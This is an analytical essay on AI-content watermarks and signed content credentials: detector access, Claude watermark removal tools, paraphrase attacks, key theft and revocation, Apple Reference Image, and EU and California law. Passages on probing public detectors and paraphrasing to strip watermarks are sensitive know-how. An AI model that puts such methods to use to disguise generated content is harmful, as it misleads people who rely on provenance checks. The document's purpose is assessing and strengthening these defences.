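On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public worldwide. People could already check files in other Google products, including Gemini, Search and Chrome (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*). Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that the system handles over a million requests a day across Google's services. The detector recognises only the marks of Google and its partners, so a negative result still doesn't rule out most open-source generators.

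An attacker with public access to a detector can test a forgery, adjust it and try again. Measurements on text by Milis and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no answer helps only a little, and much less than detailed scores do, but it isn't certain that the same holds for images. Voss reports that the SynthID Detector can go beyond a yes or no and show which regions of a partly edited picture carry the watermark. An attacker could use that to see where a removal attempt had failed.

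Google can limit the number of queries from one account or look for long series of nearly identical images. The volume of traffic makes that harder, because an attacker who submitted 10,000 variants in a day would account for only about 1 per cent of all requests and could spread them over many accounts. Google could also examine suspicious cases with a second watermark that the public detector doesn't report, much like the private key in Milis and colleagues' proposal.

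Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to test a watermark. Outsiders discovered that Amazon's could be forged because Amazon let them query its detector, and Amazon then changed the system. The argument over SynthID in April dragged on partly because there was no dedicated public detector to test the claims with. Since October, researchers have been able to run the kind of experiment described above without Google's help, but Google may have changed the encoder or decoder since the spring, so a fair test would include pictures from both periods.

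### Removal tools for Claude's text

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated* (Montti, 2026) reports that by 15 August the company had published more details, including how people could defeat the watermark. People soon released tools that they said could remove it, but none seems to have come with evidence that the tool works.

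Such evidence would be hard for the tools' makers to get. Most outsiders had no access to Anthropic's detector, so they couldn't check whether a text had a detectable mark before or after processing. If a tool's maker shows that a short answer or a piece of code comes out "clean", the tool may have done nothing, because the text may not have had a detectable mark in the first place.

A better score on an ordinary AI-text detector would prove nothing about the watermark, because those detectors analyze the style of a text and don't have Anthropic's key. Software that only strips hidden characters or formatting can't remove a watermark that lies in the choice of words.

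Tests on other text watermarks suggest that a thorough rewrite would probably remove Claude's watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested paraphrasing on openly available versions of three watermarks. Paraphrasing removed two of them from every text in which the detector had found them. The third was a version of SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based, and paraphrasing removed it from 58 of 59 texts.

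That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the detector had found the mark in only about 20 per cent of the watermarked texts before anyone paraphrased them. It also wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human-written texts. A watermark that faint is easy to lose. The study didn't test Claude's watermark, which Anthropic may have set up more effectively.

Removal also depends on how strongly the text is rewritten. When Aremu and colleagues used a standard paraphrasing model on two kinds of green-list watermark, it erased the mark in 1 to 14 per cent of cases. A version of the model built to attack watermarks erased it in 88 to 94 per cent. A tool for removing watermarks from Claude's text could perform like either one, and its users would have no way to tell which.

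To show that a tool works, its maker would need several hundred long texts in which Anthropic's detector had found the watermark, the detector's results after the tool had processed them, and readers' judgement of whether the meaning and quality had survived. The maker should also have an ordinary language model rephrase the original texts. If that removes the watermark just as often, the specialised tool has no advantage.

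## Designs and rules for recovering from a compromise

Recovering from a compromise takes five steps: noticing it, working out which content it affects, withdrawing trust from that content, replacing the secret and telling the people who relied on it. The photo agency whose key a thief copied in March did not notice until June. By then, no revocation date could separate the forgeries from the agency's own pictures. Earlier discovery would have helped, and so would a design that let the agency identify each forgery.

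### Public logs of certificates

DigiNotar's false Google certificate stayed in use for seven weeks partly because Google couldn't see that DigiNotar had issued it. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency after that breach to make such certificates visible. CAs submit website certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to list the certificate. The major browsers reject new certificates without these promises. An intruder with a false certificate must therefore either publish it, where the site's owner can find it, or have those browsers reject it.

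A log is of little use if its operator can quietly delete entries, so the log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one number remains. Changing any old entry changes that number, which other people have saved. This method also keeps proofs short. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion, and these total less than a kilobyte.

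C2PA does not appear to require a log like this. Such a log would let a camera maker search for certificates that a careless or compromised CA had issued in its name. It wouldn't have helped the photo agency, because the thief used an existing certificate. To help there, the log would have to list signatures as well. The agency could then have compared the log with its own archive every night and found, on 11 March, an entry for a picture it had never taken. Validators could reject that one entry and still accept the April photos.

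Such a log works only if validators reject signatures missing from it, which is awkward for cameras that sign offline. Outsiders could also use it to see how many pictures the agency signs and when. On Pixel phones, where every image has its own certificate, even a log of only certificates would gain an entry each time someone took a photograph.

### Smaller and shorter-lived keys

If each camera has its own key, a stolen key affects only that camera's pictures. Separate keys don't protect against a flaw that all the cameras share, as Nikon found with the Z6 III. They also let outsiders link a photographer's pictures to one another, which Google avoids by using each key only once.

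Replacing keys often also limits the damage. Suppose the photo agency had used a new key and certificate every week, and the thief copied the key for the week of 1 to 7 March. The thief could not have made the forgery of 10 March. When the agency discovered the theft in June, it could have asked the CA to revoke that week's certificate, and the signatures on its April photos would have remained valid. If the agency signs 100 pictures a day, the theft would have put at most 700 genuine ones at risk, compared with the 9,200 it signed between 1 March and the end of May with a single key for the year.

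This assumes the thief copied one key and left. An intruder who is still in the agency's system can copy each new key as it arrives, and someone who controls the agency's account with the CA can request certificates. Each new certificate also needs a new key, which some website owners forgot after Heartbleed.

Short-lived certificates still need revocation. The rules for website CAs exempt certificates that last seven days or less from revocation, since a thief has little time to use them. If a CA for cameras followed the same rule, a forgery that the thief got time-stamped on 5 March would pass for as long as validators trusted the CA. To prevent this, the CA would have to be able to revoke each weekly certificate years after it expired, with 52 certificates a year for every signer.

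### How a ten-minute certificate kept working

Sigstore, a widely used open-source system for signing software, uses certificates that last only about ten minutes. Its CA issues one after a developer proves their identity by logging in, for example with an email account. The developer signs the program and then deletes the signing key. People check the signature months later, so they need separate evidence that it dates from those ten minutes. Either a trusted time-stamp or an entry in Sigstore's public log can provide it.

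On 22 November 2026, the software security company Chainguard reported a flaw that broke this arrangement. Someone who stole a single login token could get one certificate and use it to sign new programs indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for three programming languages the same day, and the public advisory followed on 3 December. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, the flaw arose from a combination of how Sigstore accepted public keys and how it handled time-stamps, neither of which was broken on its own. Chainguard found the flaw with an AI-based testing system, one of the security products it sells, but the maintainers' immediate response suggests that they took the flaw as seriously as the company did.

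The certificate expired on schedule, but the evidence of when the signing took place was faulty. The protection from a short lifetime depends completely on that evidence when people check signatures after expiry. Buchanan's lottery ticket exposed a similar weakness in C2PA, where an accurate time-stamp appeared to cover a picture that did not exist yet. A camera maker that shortens its certificates from a year to a day therefore gains little unless validators also check what the time-stamped signature covers.

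Recovery was easier for Sigstore than it would be for media. The flaw was in the verification, so three coordinated updates fixed it for everyone who installed them, and an updated verifier can reject old forgeries as well as new ones. If a thief has signed a picture with a stolen key, updating the validator doesn't help, because the signature itself is valid.

### What C2PA's certification adds

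C2PA's conformance programme covers products that create credentials, products that check them, and certificate authorities. A company signs a legal agreement, supplies evidence that it meets the requirements, and then appears on a public list. For products that create credentials, C2PA derived security objectives from the threats in *Security Considerations* and set requirements for meeting each objective at different levels.

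Before a CA issues a certificate, it examines evidence about the product's architecture, such as where the product keeps the signing key. It also examines evidence about the product's state when it requests the certificate, which might include whether the product has the latest security update. The CA then records the security level in the certificate.

The second kind of evidence is more useful after a compromise. Once a manufacturer has patched a flaw, the CA can refuse new certificates to devices without the patch, and honest owners can get certificates again by updating. This works best when certificates have short lifetimes, because an unpatched device with a one-year certificate can keep using it for months. It also relies on evidence that the device itself produces. Google's servers issued certificates to a phone that Buchanan controlled, even though Google's Pixel Camera app had the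 highest assurance level C2PA defines.

The recorded level could help investigators decide which pictures to doubt first. If researchers found a way to defeat the protections required at Level 1, a newsroom could search its archive for pictures signed at that level. But the level describes the product when the CA issued the certificate, and it doesn't fall if someone later discovers a weakness.

Archives can prepare for a compromise by adding missing time-stamps and certificate status to their files. C2PA compares the results to the long-term and archival grades of electronic signature in European standards. If the photo agency had time-stamped any unstamped pictures at the end of each month, its offline photos from January would still have been valid after a revocation dated 1 March. The time-stamps have to be added before the theft, because one from June would be later than the revocation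 date.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple designed Apple Reference Image separately from C2PA and built in revocation from the start. Apple (2026) published the design on 15 September. It covers the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and the photographer has to choose a special camera mode. The design has two phases, which Apple compares to making a film negative and developing it.

In Apple's Reference Image feature, each camera sensor generates its own signing key when the factory first starts it up and never releases the private half, according to *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026). Apple certifies only the public half. Sam Gregory works at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has developed tools for trustworthy video, and Apple briefed Gregory before the launch.

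When the photographer selects the mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state in which its built-in software cannot modify the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives it. A separate security chip in the phone signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom. The signed bundle stays on the phone as a "digital negative".

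Having the sensor sign the pixels before the operating system receives them closes the gap that Buchanan used on the Pixel, where the security chip signed whatever the operating system gave it. Someone who takes control of an iPhone's operating system can't change the pixels without breaking the signature.

### Two bounds on the time of capture

A C2PA time-stamp sets only a latest possible capture time, so an old video can pass as recent. Apple adds an earliest possible time. The phone requests a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, so the picture must be newer than the token. After capture, the phone requests another token, which sets the latest possible time.

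If the phone gets one token at 14:00 and a second at 14:10, and the photographer takes a picture at 14:09, the record shows that the picture dates from those ten minutes. If the phone loses its connection at 08:00 and regains it at 20:00, a picture taken at noon gets a twelve-hour window. The design should also limit how far a dishonest owner can falsify the time of capture, because holding on to an old token or delaying the second one widens the window but leaves the true time inside it.

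With a reference image, Apple runs the time service itself, so one company vouches for the sensor, the time and the finished picture. C2PA signers can use a time-stamp service independent of the camera maker, so that a dishonest or compromised manufacturer can't choose the date on its own.

### Developing the negative on Apple's servers

The negative is raw sensor data, which must be processed before people can view it as a picture. If the photographer decides to develop it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers built so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data they process. The servers check the sensor's signature, confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, and do only the processing needed to make the image viewable. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that outside experts can examine the software to verify that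 it doesn't alter the scene.

Apple's signing service then signs the finished image. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, whoever took it, and Apple says it aims to keep outsiders from telling whether any two came from the same phone. The photographer also keeps the ordinary version of the photo and can edit it freely, but anything they erase from it remains in the reference image.

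Gregory reports that, besides checking signatures, the servers use an AI model to check whether the raw data has the physical characteristics that Apple's sensors should produce. The model, whose workings Apple keeps secret, scores each picture and keeps a running score for each sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's technical description doesn't specify whether these checks look for photographs of a screen, which other secure camera apps have long tried to detect.

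### What Apple can revoke

Apple can revoke a single photo or all the photos from one sensor. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), published before the launch, describes a privacy notice in a test version of the iPhone software. According to the notice, Apple's servers give each authenticated image a unique identifier, and Apple can refuse to authenticate new pictures from a suspect sensor and withdraw authentication from past ones. Apple receives the results of the assessment, some sensor data and a hash, but not the raw photo.

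Revoking single photos avoids the photo agency's problem with dates. If Apple learns that one photo is false, it can revoke that photo without affecting earlier or later ones. If it learns that someone has tampered with the sensor, it can find the other photos from the same source, which Google has no obvious way to do with its single-use certificates. Apple can do both without telling the public whose phone it was.

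| | C2PA with one key per camera | Google's Pixel Camera | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can link two pictures from one device | Anyone | Nobody, if Google keeps no records | Apple's revocation system |
| What the issuer can withdraw after one forgery | Pictures from that camera, if need be from a chosen date | That picture | That picture, or all from that sensor |
| What is at risk if the central secret leaks | Everything under the CA | Everything under Google's CA | Every reference image |

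If a whole sensor is revoked because an owner or second-hand buyer tampers with a phone in its third year, pictures from the first two years could lose their authenticated status. The running score can also be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that photographers used this mode on 20 million phones and Apple's model wrongly flagged one sensor in 100,000. Then 200 honest people would lose the authentication of every reference image they had taken. Apple has published no such error rate. Because the model is secret, they would find it hard to dispute the result.

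### The risk of a single signature

The shared signature protects photographers' privacy, but if an intruder copied the key of Apple's signing service, or got the service to sign false images as DigiNotar's intruder did with false certificates, the forgeries would carry the same signature as every genuine reference image. Viewers would have no camera certificate to check instead. InfoQ reports that developers also criticised the anonymity promise for depending on Apple's cloud.

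Apple could recover in two ways, though it is not clear that it has planned for either. It could keep a list of the identifiers it has issued and treat any others as forged. Or it could replace its signing key and let photographers develop their negatives again, since a thief with Apple's key can't produce a sensor's signature. But once a photographer develops a negative, the iPhone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the photographer restores it. Anyone who expects to need a picture as evidence years later would be wise to keep the negative.

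Apple has an advantage for now because it controls the viewing software. People can view reference images on iPhones, iPads and Macs, all of which Apple can update, whereas Nikon had to wait for other developers to turn on a check. Apple has promised that other companies will have viewers, and those will also have to check for revoked images.

Apple's design protects better against a compromised phone than C2PA as camera makers use it today, and it is more precise in what it can withdraw. But its worst case is worse, because no second company provides evidence that would survive a failure at Apple. I expect the protection against compromised phones to matter more often, since phones are much easier to get hold of than a well-guarded signing service, but a single failure of the service could affect far more pictures. No successful forgery of a reference image appears to be public, though researchers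 have had the system for less than three months.

### Apple's criticism of C2PA

Apple writes that systems based on C2PA attach provenance information after capture and certify the editing history from then on. It argues that a failure anywhere in that chain undermines the result and that viewers can't detect it. It also says these systems can endanger photographers by tying an image to a person or device. Earlier systems took the time from the device's operating system, which Apple considers inadequate.

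The first criticism is well supported. The Z6 III and the Pixel both signed false images, and the validators could not detect this. The privacy criticism applies to cameras that use one certificate for all their pictures, but not to Google's single-use certificates. The criticism about time is unfair to the C2PA standard, which provides for independent time-stamps.

Apple's system shows what a sensor captured. Unlike C2PA, it doesn't record how an editor later cropped or retouched the photo, and it doesn't cover pictures from AI generators or other companies' cameras. The podcaster Bart Busschots at first thought Apple had needlessly reinvented C2PA, but later concluded that it had solved "a subtly different problem" and that both systems had a place (Busschots (2026), in *Apple Reference Image -v- C2PA*). C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. Gregory, who helped assess the possible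 harms of the C2PA standard, praised Apple's sensor signing, its separation of trust from identity and its ability to respond to a failure.

### Rotating a watermark key

Watermark providers can limit the damage from a leak by changing keys on a schedule, so that a stolen key exposes only one period's content. If an AI company uses a new key every month and March's key leaks, the company can set its detector to ignore that key, and only the genuine images from March will wrongly appear unmarked.

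As with randomly chosen keys, each key that the detector has to check adds false alarms. If one key has a false positive rate of α and the keys behave independently, the chance that at least one of K keys gives a false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^K

With a false-alarm rate α of 0.01 per cent per key and 50 keys, a little over four years' worth, the overall rate is about 0.5 per cent. A service that scans a million unmarked images would get about 5,000 false alarms, compared with 100 with one key. If the keys are not independent, as may happen when several share one image decoder, the overall rate changes but cannot exceed α times the number of keys, K.

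The operator can restore the original rate by setting a stricter threshold for each key, but will then miss more marked content. The table shows this trade-off for the green-list text watermark, assuming that half the vocabulary is on the favoured list, that an average of 65 per cent of tokens in marked texts are favoured, and that tokens are independent of one another.

| | One key | 50 keys, same threshold | 50 keys, stricter threshold |
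|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Favoured tokens needed, out of 200 | 127 | 127 | 133 |
| Marked texts of 200 tokens detected | 70% | 70% | 36% |
| Marked texts of 400 tokens detected | 99% | 99% | 92% |

Rotation therefore has little downside for long texts but a serious one for short texts. The detector also has to do up to 50 times as much computation, unless something else about the file suggests when the provider made it.

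Rotation protects less against an intruder on the detection servers. A company can destroy an old signing key once it stops using it, because anyone can check the old signatures with the public key. With a symmetric watermark, the detector needs the old secret for as long as people want to check old content, so all 50 keys have to stay available, and someone who breaks into the detector may get them all at once. The company would do better to keep the old keys in separate, better-protected systems, even if checks of older content took longer.

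A watermark key that changes every month doesn't prove when content was watermarked, because a thief can keep using March's key in October. Choosing among several keys at random makes a watermark harder to copy from samples, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen key. If the secret is an image encoder, rotating it also requires training a new network.

### Combining watermarks, credentials and records

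A company that uses both a watermark and a credential has to decide whether to recognize an image as its own when only one of them is present. If it requires both, a forger must defeat two systems, but platforms strip credentials so often that the company would miss most of its genuine output. If it accepts either one, it finds more of its images, but a forger needs only one leaked secret.

Signed credentials and watermarks are more useful as a check on each other. If a picture has both a camera maker's credential and an AI company's watermark, someone may have stolen the camera's key, forged the watermark or used an AI editor that didn't record the edit. An investigator can't tell which from the conflict, but should not accept either result alone. This check helps only if one break-in can't expose both secrets, so a company shouldn't keep its signing key and its watermark key on the same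 server.

A provider can also keep a record of what its models have generated, usually as a fingerprint, a short summary that barely changes when somebody resizes or compresses the image. This record can repair much of the damage from a leaked watermark key. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 190,000 of a provider's images and 40,760 others, nearly all with forged marks, so a "marked" verdict was right only 82 per cent of the time. Suppose the provider also looks up each flagged image in its record, and the lookup finds 98 per cent of its own images and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of the others. That leaves 186,200 genuine images and about 41 false matches, so the verdict is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

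A provider's records can also supply the cutoff date that watermarks lack. If the provider gets a trusted time-stamp every day for a hash of its whole record, it can't backdate new entries. After a leak on 1 June, it could still recognise an old mark on any image recorded by then, and treat the same mark on any other image as forged.

Fingerprints for the 180 billion items that carry SynthID marks would take 180 terabytes at a kilobyte each, which is little for a company of Google's size. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a lasting record of everything people generate could reveal what they made, and the problem is worse for text from private conversations. Fingerprint matching is also error-prone for images that look alike. Records don't cover open models that people run on their own computers. They also don't help with a real photograph that somebody has put through the provider's own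 editing tool, because the mark and the record are both genuine even though the scene is real.

### Telling the public, and what the law requires

People who look at photographs are usually not customers of the company whose key has leaked, so an email to registered users won't reach them. A useful public notice would identify the affected certificates or watermark keys, give the earliest date the compromise could have begun, and explain which past results people should no longer rely on. Nikon gave its users that last explanation in 2025, but Canon's earlier notice omitted it.

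The new laws on marking AI content leave recovery from a leak mostly to the companies. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't mention certificates, keys or breaches. A regulator could argue that a watermark is no longer reliable once its key has leaked, so the provider must replace it. That argument could have some force because the fine for breaking Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it is an interpretation of the article, which sets no deadline for a repair and doesn't require providers to tell the public.

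It is less certain whether the EU's code of practice, which companies can adopt voluntarily to show that they comply, requires them to recover from a compromise. Under the first draft, from December 2025, companies would offer free detection tools and make their marks withstand deliberate attacks, including removal and copying. The draft did not appear to set out a procedure for revoking a certificate, replacing a leaked key or announcing a compromise. The final code requires two layers of marking, which gives a company a fallback if one fails, but that requirement does not oblige the company to repair the failed layer.

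California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature amended and delayed it. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool that detects it. Providers may restrict access to the tool in response to demonstrable security risks, and they must collect users' feedback on how well it works. Providers that break these rules face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

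The Act's one strict deadline for revocation applies to licences. If a provider learns that a licensee has changed its AI system so that the system can no longer add the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Act sets no such deadline for revoking a signing certificate or a watermark key, and it does not require anyone to announce that one has leaked.

From January 2027, the California law will require large platforms to look for standard provenance data in the content people upload, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. From 2028, camera and phone makers must offer the option to add such data on new devices. More people will therefore see credentials, but the law doesn't expressly require platforms to check whether a certificate has been revoked, so users may see forged credentials that a check would have caught.

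The nearest thing to a duty of notice is in a more general law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products must report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and must inform affected users. A flaw that let criminals sign false images with a camera would plausibly qualify. A researcher's demonstration, such as those on the Z6 III and the Pixel, probably would not, because the duty depends on malicious use. The users the manufacturer must inform are the cameras' owners, not the people the false images may have misled.
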